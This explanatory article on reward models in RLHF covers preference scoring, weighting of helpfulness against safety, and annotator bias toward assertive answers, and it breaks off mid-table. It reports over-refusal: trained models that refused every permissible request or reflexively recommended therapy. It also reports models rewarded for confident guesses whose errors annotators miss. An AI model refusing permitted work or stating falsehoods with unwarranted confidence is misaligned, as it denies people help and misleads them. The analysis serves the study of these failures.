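# How a reward model balances helpfulness, caution and assertiveness

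## What does a reward model score, and why must one number carry several aims?

A reward model is a program that takes a request and one answer to it and returns a number. Developers use that number to train a language model, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the last stages in building a chat assistant.

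RLHF follows two earlier stages of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text over trillions of fragments. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that after both stages a model can still give answers that are unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe. RLHF tackles this by scoring the trained model's own answers (most papers call this model the "policy"). The reward model has to combine all three faults into one number, even though avoiding one can mean committing another. For example, refusing to answer is safe but unhelpful, while a confident guess can be useful but may be false. Whoever builds the reward model therefore decides, knowingly or not, how much risk to accept for a more helpful answer, and when a plain statement is better than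 a hedged one or none.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on a large set of comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that comparisons are used because judging is much easier than writing, and people can often pick out the better of two answers when they could not have written it. On some interfaces, annotators also rate how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so annotators had to favour one answer. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces each judgement to a preference pair, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This discards most of the detail in the ratings as well as the reason for the choice, so an annotator who rejected an answer because it was dangerous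 leaves the same record as one who found it dull.

The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the scores fix the odds of each comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To train the reward model, developers adjust it until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so pairs scored in the wrong order account for most of the correction to the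 model.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for one request therefore changes neither the ranking of its answers nor the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model could give 7 to a good answer about tax law and 2 to an equally good answer about poetry, and no preference pair would correct it.

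How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six open reward models each pick the top 30% from a pool of answers to many requests, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for other answers to the same request, and had the models pick again. This changed no ranking within a request, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the subtracted averages had held some real information about quality. The largest fall came from a model trained only on preference pairs, although nothing in its loss puts that information in the scores. Ranking answers to the same request more accurately doesn't guarantee better selection across requests either. Among small reward models that the two researchers trained, the most accurate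 ranked 76.1% of such pairs correctly, against 75.3% for another, but selected a set rated 0.118 points lower. A reward score of 4 for refusing one request and 1 for refusing another is therefore weak evidence about which refusal was better. A preference-trained score supports comparisons between answers to the same request, which are the comparisons training needs.

### What training does with the score

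In a common form of the training step, the model being trained samples several answers to a request, perhaps eight or sixteen, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from every score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and some versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores. Answers that scored above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. The process repeats many thousands of times with new requests.

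Subtracting the average cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a request. Training therefore makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average, even if the answer is poor. If all eight answers are refusals with the same score, the scores don't change the trained model.

A second term keeps the trained model near its starting point. In the formulation that Wang and colleagues give, the quantity to maximise is

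average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the charge is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability. Suppose that an answer has become twenty times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.3 points. The usual reason for the charge is that a reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble the ones it learned from, and a high score for something very different may mean little. Developers of reasoning models often drop the term, as Lambert notes.

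The scorer in this loop doesn't have to be a model trained on preference pairs. In mathematics and programming, code can often check the answer. For tasks without a checkable answer, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took the reward from rubrics, which are lists of separately judged criteria. By 2026 developers were combining all of these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes a reward system with three kinds of grader. It explains that fixed rules are precise but limited to what a rule can express, while language-model graders are harder to exploit but more erratic. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another such report, describes rule checkers for logic and code, language-model verifiers for scientific questions, and a grader that compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference. For research reports, a judge marks the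 work against a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The term "reward model" now loosely covers the whole system. However many graders there are, the training step described here still takes one number per answer.

### Two kinds of caution, and assertiveness

Much of the confusion about what a reward model balances comes from treating "safe", "careful" and "modest" as synonyms, so the three qualities need separate names.

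Caution about harm means declining or limiting an answer because it could help someone do damage. Caution about error means marking an answer as uncertain (hedging) or saying that one does not know instead of answering (abstaining), because the answer may be false. Assertiveness is how firmly an answer states its claims, whether or not they are true.

Someone might ask a harmless question, such as how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The standard limit is 4 grams in 24 hours, and packets carry dosing instructions. Here are four ways to answer.

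| Answer | Caution about harm | Caution about error | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "The limit is 4 grams in 24 hours." | None | None | High |
| Hedged: "I believe it is 4 grams in 24 hours, but I'm not certain, so check the packet." | None | High | Low |
| General guidance only: "Follow the packet, and never combine two products that contain paracetamol." | Some | None | High |
| Refusal: "I can't discuss doses of medicines." | Full | None | Makes no claim about the dose |

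The hedged answer gives the same figure as the plain one, so it does nothing to prevent misuse. The general guidance withholds the figure but is as firm as any answer in the table. The refusal shows neither assertiveness nor caution about error, so the two are not simply opposites. A tentative tone doesn't prove caution about error either, because a model can lower its assertiveness out of habit, adding "I'm not certain" to every answer, including those it almost never gets wrong. If the plain answer gave 8 grams instead of 4, it would be just as assertive, but dangerous.

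The right amount of caution about error depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, while the right amount of caution about harm depends on who might be asking and what the answer would let them do. If the person had just written about wanting to die, the plain answer would still be true, but it would be a bad one to give. In cases of misuse, accuracy increases the danger, since correct instructions for a poison are more dangerous than botched ones. Both cautions apply in medicine, where a false figure can injure someone who meant no harm, but the remedy there is to give the correct figure or acknowledge uncertainty about it.

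The difference is clearest when the model abstains. "I don't know the limit" and "I can't discuss doses" both leave the reader without a number. The first is honest if the model does not know. The second is over-refusal if the developer's rules allow the request, as most would. A grader that checks only whether the answer contains the figure would score them the same.

### The exchange rate

Now put these answers through a score. The simplest way to get one number out of several graders is to multiply each grader's mark by a stated weight and add up the results; *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this weighted sum as the form of a rubric reward. With two objectives it reads

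reward = (weight of helpfulness × helpfulness) + (weight of safety × safety)

If safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, one point of safety offsets two points of helpfulness. Changing an answer in a way that loses one point of safety raises its combined score if it gains three points of helpfulness, but lowers it if it gains only one. Training will push the trained model to give up some of one quality for more of the other whenever that raises the combined score.

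Two published rewards illustrate the arithmetic, though neither concerns safety. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system for generating teaching materials in which the reward for a slide is 0.6 times a score from a vision-language model plus 0.4 times a score from layout rules, both on a scale from 0 to 5. One extra point from the vision-language model therefore offsets 1.5 layout points lost to colliding elements or overflowing tables.

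When a reward combines two scores, the rate at which one trades against the other depends on their scales as well as their weights. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. Its reward combines a rubric score with a pass-or-fail check at a ratio of nine to one. The rubric score is five times the average mark on five criteria, each marked from 1 to 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. The check is worth 0 or 25. If the ratio means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and a prediction can make up for that by raising its average rubric mark by a little over half a point.

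For the paracetamol question, suppose one grader marks helpfulness out of 10 and another, overcautious grader marks safety out of 10, taking off marks for any mention of a dose. The marks are invented. The last three columns give each answer's distance from the group average, which the training step uses. In these columns, safety counts the same as helpfulness, twice as much and three times as much, respectively.

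| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | Safety ×2 | Safety ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 6 | +2.25 | +0.5 | −1.25 |
| Hedged | 7 | 6 | +0.25 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| General guidance | 4 | 9 | +0.25 | +1.5 | +2.75 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | −2.75 | −0.5 | +1.75 |

At equal weights, training favours the plain answer. Doubling the safety weight puts general guidance ahead, and at triple the weight, training makes refusal more likely and the plain answer less likely, even though the graders' marks stay the same. If the safety grader had given all four answers the same mark, as it arguably should for a harmless question that anyone can answer by reading a packet, subtracting the average would have cancelled safety out, and its weight would have made no difference. A stated weight affects training only where the marks differ, which is one reason why an objective's effective weight,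 its real influence on what the trained model learns, can differ from the number the designers chose.

The hedged answer scores two points below the plain one in every column. It loses those points on helpfulness and gains none back, because neither grader checks whether the model had reason to doubt its figure. A reward with no term for caution about error still penalizes hedging, and in this case the penalty is the same whether the model is right 99 times in 100 or half the time.

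A developer may hold that no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety, however small, but no finite weight on safety can express that preference. Even with a weight of 100 on safety, one point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of a hundredth of a point of safety. The classical case for putting all wants on one scale is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity matters most here because it rules out absolute priorities. Lambert argues that in RLHF essentially none of the four axioms holds, because annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing and sometimes run in circles.

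A reward model trained only on preference pairs has no stated weights for helpfulness and safety, but its scores still trade one against the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model under the name "scalar collapse". An answer can be safe but unhelpful, and a single score has to reflect both. If annotators choose a fuller answer over a safer one half the time, the formula gives the two answers equal scores, so the extra help counts as much as the extra safety. Annotators set this trade-off one comparison at a time, most likely without thinking of it as a trade-off.

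## What balance does a reward model learn when nobody sets the weights?

If a developer sets no weights, the reward model learns them from the preference pairs. The penalty it gives a refusal or a dangerous detail depends on which requests are in the data, which answers the annotators compared, and what they thought they were judging.

### Anthropic's two sets of comparisons

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two separate sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the first, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke it into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers then treated that answer as the rejected one. They largely let the workers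 decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

The collection began with 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harm. Later rounds added 74,000 about helpfulness and only 2,000 about harm. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include this ratio, but the ratio affects the reward model's scores.

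Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a helpfulness-trained model that does worse must be scoring the more harmful answer higher in most cases. This makes sense because carrying out a harmful request is a way of being helpful. Reward models trained on both kinds of data did well on both, and the results of larger models depended much less on the proportions of the mix.

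However, many early versions of the language models that Bai and colleagues trained on these scores gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that refusing is easy to learn, because "I can't answer that" earns close to the top score on a provocative request, while an ordinary request always has a more helpful answer. The trained model's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data when its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

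The data collection made this worse because workers always picked the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from it. After the first turn, the data therefore had hardly any examples of good replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. The reward model had little basis for scoring such a reply above a flat refusal. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness requests when training the language model. This changed how often each of the reward model's scoring tendencies affected training, but left the reward model itself unchanged.

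Caution about error got its weight just as haphazardly. Workers were instructed that lying isn't helpful but weren't expected to check facts, so a falsehood could lower an answer's score only if someone noticed it. Workers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work.

### A model that refused every permissible request

A more drastic case comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tested a method that scores answers against written rules, and wanted to compare it with a model trained on human judgements. To train that model, they sent safety-related requests to annotators who had been labelling similar material for months. The annotators sampled four answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7. Where the policy called for a refusal, a short and polite one earned 7, a long-winded one less, and forbidden content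 1. The policy was to comply with requests that only sounded risky, such as asking the model to classify a hateful text.

The comparisons built from these ratings made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% were about helpfulness and included no requests for unsafe content. The first language model trained with this reward model got a perfect score for safety, but it refused every permissible request in the test set.

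The researchers traced the fault to the answers that annotators had sampled for permissible requests. The instructions asked for four diverse answers but did not say how often one should be a refusal, and only a third of the permissible requests had a refusal among the low-rated answers. The training set included 2,679 requests to comply with and 2,679 to refuse outright, so a refusal was the good answer about three times as often as it was a bad one. A reward model can fit such data fairly well by scoring refusals high everywhere.

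The safety data probably had this effect, despite being only 1% of the total, because the other 99% had no unsafe requests and so contained few refusals of any kind. That made the safety data almost the only evidence on how to score a refusal. The size of a data set is therefore a poor guide to its influence, which depends on how many pairs compare one kind of answer with another and which of the two is preferred.

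Mu and colleagues then compared the average scores that three reward models gave to helpful answers and to refusals on a set of permissible requests. The models were the original, one trained on the corrected data described below, and one trained on helpfulness data alone. The original scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

A reward model can cause blanket refusal if it scores refusing a permissible request only slightly below answering it. Suppose that refusing a permissible request loses 0.1 points and answering a forbidden one loses 3. A language model unsure which kind of request it has received will score best, on average, by refusing whenever the chance that the request is forbidden exceeds about 3%. If refusing a permissible request loses 2 points instead, the threshold rises to 40%.

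To fix this, the researchers replaced one non-ideal answer to each permissible request with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50, then trained again. The second model no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of permissible requests, compared with about 2% for a model trained on helpfulness data alone. The researchers found the original fault only after a full run of reinforcement learning, although they could have found it beforehand by comparing the average scores of refusals and helpful answers.

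### When annotators judge by different standards

OpenAI's annotators all worked from one policy, but annotators often don't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the aim in the instructions, the annotator's income or a lapse of attention. Mu and colleagues found an example in rankings of replies to people who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The pairs don't record the assumption that the user is in the US.

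A reward model has to merge all these standards into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training does so by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, regardless of how strong each preference was. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins against all its rivals must add up to its total wins in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. An answer with more total wins therefore needs a higher score.

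In this small example with invented marks, ten annotators compare answers to a request that carries some risk. Six judge by helpfulness and four by safety. The last two columns give the share of comparisons each answer wins, first with three answers in the data and then with a fourth, a muddled version of the guarded answer.

| Answer | Mark from the 6 helpfulness judges | Mark from the 4 safety judges | Average mark | Wins, three answers | Wins, four answers |
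|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Guarded | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 50% | 67% |
| Muddled guarded | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | not included | 33% |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% | 40% |

Of the three answers in the data, the full answer has the lowest average mark but the highest reward score. Six annotators preferred it to the guarded answer by one point, and four preferred the guarded answer by nine, but the pairwise data record only the six-to-four split, not the size of each preference. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the three answers scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The gaps are small because every comparison splits 60–40, even though the annotators within each group all agree.

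The guarded answer gains ten wins and moves into first place when the muddled answer is added, because all ten annotators rank the muddled answer below it. No annotator has changed their mind, and the full answer would still beat each of the others in a straight vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count, which does not always select an option that beats every rival head-to-head. A developer who chooses which bad answers to include is therefore also choosing weights. OpenAI's repair relied on the same effect when it added refusals for better answers to beat.

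Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer (under a mild condition on that distribution). This is a fair description of tired annotators, but not of a mix of helpfulness and safety judges, who agree about most answers and disagree sharply about a few. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because they also prove that any deterministic method that uses only comparisons gets the average utility wrong for some population of annotators.

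It is less clear whether the average is the right target. An average gives strong preferences more weight than a Borda count does. The paper's example in favour of this is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Under a Borda count, the majority's mild preference hides information that a minority badly needs. But the paper warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

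The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed list of answers, and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a related objection from Dai and Fleisig, that a language model's possible outputs are not a short list of candidates and that the model producing them changes as the data come in. The Borda count is best treated as a result that mixed data tend to move a reward model toward, not one it will match exactly.

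Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's data, training one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the combined model picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5%, about chance, for the harmlessness model.

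One remedy is to have the reward model predict a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. The spread is wide where the annotators' standards conflict. Ranking answers by a value near the bottom of the spread cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This gives more weight to caution about harm without needing to know which pairs came from which set.

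### Two aims inside one network

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale and also examined the networks' internals. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, one for each combination of six small starting language models, three choices of data (helpful, harmless or both) and three random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of test cases in which a reward model scored the better answer higher.

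| Test | Helpful data only | Harmless data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Innocent questions that sound alarming (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Requests to refuse (XSTest) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Offensive requests to refuse | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |

As at Anthropic four years earlier, each model trained on only one aim ranks responses backwards on the other. The models trained on both do no worse on ordinary instructions. They score refusals above compliance 87% of the time for offensive requests, but only 42% of the time for dangerous ones. They also score a refusal above a proper answer for more than a third of the innocent questions. The same mix of data therefore produced too little caution about dangerous requests and too much about innocent questions, and changing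 the overall ratio would probably improve one at the expense of the other.

In one part of LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction, the reward models trained for harmlessness scored 74% and those trained for helpfulness scored 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that these models give lower scores to whatever looks helpful, which works on LLMBar but fails badly on ordinary instructions.

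The paper identifies the neurons tied to each aim as the 10% with the highest average activation on the data for that aim. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on safety tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Doing the same in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on safety tests by about 5. The paper concludes that neurons serving one aim suppress the other. These results are weak support for that, because a model that scores below chance will improve if any kind of damage moves it towards guessing. Most of the changes do move accuracy towards chance, and the scores the models assigned were closer to zero after the neurons were switched off.

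Their other experiments are more informative. The neuron sets for the two aims overlapped by about 50%, against 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those tied to only one aim lowered them by about a point at most. They then copied activations into these models from each specialist model in turn, and scored whether the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On safety tests, the average was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen ones. On helpfulness tests, the averages were much closer, at −0.04 and +0.09. So there is reasonable evidence that the two aims compete for the same neurons on safety tests, but very little that they do on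 helpfulness tests.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the reward models that developers use now. The largest model in the experiment has 1.7 billion parameters, and half of the starting points came from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019. In the other family, SmolLM2, training on both aims left validation accuracy about 6 points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, but only about 1 point below it at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such trend. Bai and colleagues, whose reward models went up to 52 billion parameters, also found that size helped, so much of the interference may be limited to small models. All 54 models in the experiment also learned from the same crowdworkers' choices, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not train a language model on any of the resulting scores.

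### Reading the balance off the scores

A developer who inherits a reward model can try to estimate its weights after the fact. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, again trained partly on Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in the data for 19 features. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted a regression of the form

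reward = baseline for the request + sum of (coefficient × feature present or absent)

Each coefficient, or "feature imprint", estimates how many points a feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. Since nobody set explicit weights for the model, these estimates are the closest thing to them that can be recovered. They describe the model's scores, not what a language model would learn from them.

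The baseline was an earlier version of the same reward model, not yet trained on Anthropic's data. Its imprint for harmlessness was −0.85, meaning that it scored harmless texts lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. After training on the data, the imprint for harmlessness rose to 2.09, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, and the imprint for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this estimate, the trained model weighted harmlessness about two and a half times as heavily as eloquence.

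After training, the reward model still scored 26% of the pairs against the annotators' choice, down from 43% before, and 8% of all pairs had changed from agreement to disagreement. Not all of these disagreements are faults in the reward model. Where the reward model had disagreed with the annotators both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with them throughout. Revel and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to confused labels, and in 73% of pairs GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the two intended features favoured neither text. The two models might also share a bias that the annotators lacked. The coefficients also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when a different model did the labelling. The reward model has only 435 million parameters, so the figures are better taken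 as a demonstration of the method than as typical weights.

In a second test, which did not rely on the regression of scores, the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. They looked at cases where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect: when rewording made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other answer rose by 13%.

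## Why do reward models favour assertive answers?

Reward models are swayed by hedging as well as by positive tone. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that they give hedged answers lower scores. This matters more than the effect of tone because a hedge can contain information that the reader needs. The penalty may arise because annotators like firm answers, or because they fail to notice when a firm answer is false.

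### Annotators miss errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied the human judgements that reward models learn from. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, and another for a cautious and uncertain one, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Two more varied the complexity of the language, and a baseline had no instruction about style. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness.

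Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher quality ratings, since an answer may seem assertive because it is good. Annotators also rated assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. Models told to sound uncertain refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline. One uncertain answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe claimed no knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. An annotator could rate that answer lower for its content alone.

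The error counts are better evidence. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals and checked a sample of the remaining answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, according to the annotators and according to the researchers.

| Instruction to the model | Flagged by annotators | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
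| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the annotators flagged the fewest. If every flag fell on a real error and the sample was representative, annotators caught more than half of the errors in the uncertain answers but only about one in eleven in the authoritative ones. They missed the rest even though they had been instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information in the request.

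The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per instruction if they split them evenly, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is just two or three answers. The uncertain answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Neither point explains why annotators flagged only 2.2% of the authoritative answers when the researchers found errors in 24.6%.

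An earlier part of the study suggests why missed errors are penalised so little. Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators mark ten types of error in 900 answers and another group rate the answers' overall quality, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Annotators also agreed with one another much more about refusals than about factual errors, which take more work to identify.

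If annotators treat "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that doesn't know the answer will earn a better rating, on average, by guessing. A guess that sounds authoritative will do better still, because annotators are less likely to notice if it is wrong. A reward model trained on these ratings would give too little reward for caution about errors, even if no annotator disliked hedging.

### A penalty on hedging, but no bonus for emphasis

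In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) directly tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which also produced the one Revel and colleagues analysed. They used the model to score replies to questions about countries' capitals. The replies used 30 phrases common in language models' output. Some strengthened the claim ("I'm 100% certain it's"), some weakened it ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"), and some stated it plainly.

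In a separate experiment, 25 people saw a question and only the opening words of a reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table shows their choices alongside the reward model's scores.

| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakened | −1.86 | 10% |

Hedged replies scored nearly six points below plain ones, and emphatic replies scored more than three points below plain ones. People relied on plain and emphatic wording about equally, so if the reward model were scoring only how certain a reply sounds, the two should have had similar scores.

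These differences are very large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a six-point lead means annotators would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues found only a slight preference for plain texts in four sets of comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When annotators compared a plain text with a hedged one, they chose the plain one about 9% more often. Fitting the formula to those choices alone would put the two kinds of text less than 0.2 points apart.

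One likely reason for the mismatch is that the test replies were so short. Two answers in an ordinary comparison differ in many ways besides a hedge, but in a reply of a few words the hedge is most of the text. The paper describes each response as a marker "like 'I think it's'", so it is unclear whether the name of a capital followed. If none did, the reward model was scoring fragments unlike its training data. The scores are therefore better evidence that the reward model penalizes hedging than of how much it would penalize a hedge in a full answer.

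Hosking's annotators gave the lowest quality ratings to answers written to sound uncertain, and rated authoritative answers only slightly above the baseline. Most of the difference therefore came from marking down uncertainty, as it did in Zhou's reward model.

Emphasis slightly raised ratings in one study and lowered scores in the other, but the two studies tested different things. An instruction to be authoritative changes a whole answer, including its vocabulary and what it covers, while adding "I'm 100% certain" changes only one sentence. People may well like an expert's manner and still find that phrase odd.

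This evidence suggests that training mainly pushes a model to drop its hedges rather than add emphasis. A plain statement is already highly assertive, and Zhou's participants treated it that way. In the preference data, annotators also chose plain texts about 9% more often than emphatic ones.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

To find out whether a reward model penalizes uncertainty even where it is appropriate, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only the confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with RewardBench, a standard test of paired better and worse answers. They added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer.

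A sensible reward model would score the better answer higher when it came with a high confidence score, and the worse answer higher when it came with a low one. For both answers, the reward models usually scored the high-confidence version higher. When the researchers attached low confidence to the better answer and high confidence to the worse one, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they had without confidence scores.

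This is cleaner evidence of bias than the earlier experiments, because the two versions of an answer differed only in a number. But it doesn't directly test hedging about falsehoods, since the worse answer in a RewardBench pair isn't always false and people don't usually hedge by writing "Confidence: 2". Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally lack such scores, so the reward models had little data from which to learn what the number should mean.

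They tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used). Each chosen and rejected answer appears once with high confidence and once with low confidence, and the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term falls as high confidence raises the score of the chosen answer, and the second falls as low confidence raises the score of the rejected one. The loss never compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the method has to start from a reward model that can already tell them apart. In the researchers' test, retraining made no significant difference to how it ranked answers without confidence scores.

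The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 1.8 if it states 20%. An answer that scores −1 earns −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 20%.

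Confidence works here like the size of a bet. At zero confidence, the reward is always the average, however good or bad the answer. At full confidence, the answer's distance from the average doubles. The formula's weakness is that the reward changes in a straight line with confidence, so the best strategy is to state 100% when the answer's expected score is above average and zero when it is below. A model therefore has no incentive to state 70% when 70% is accurate.

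The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The last column gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means stated confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

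| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answers stated more confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 |
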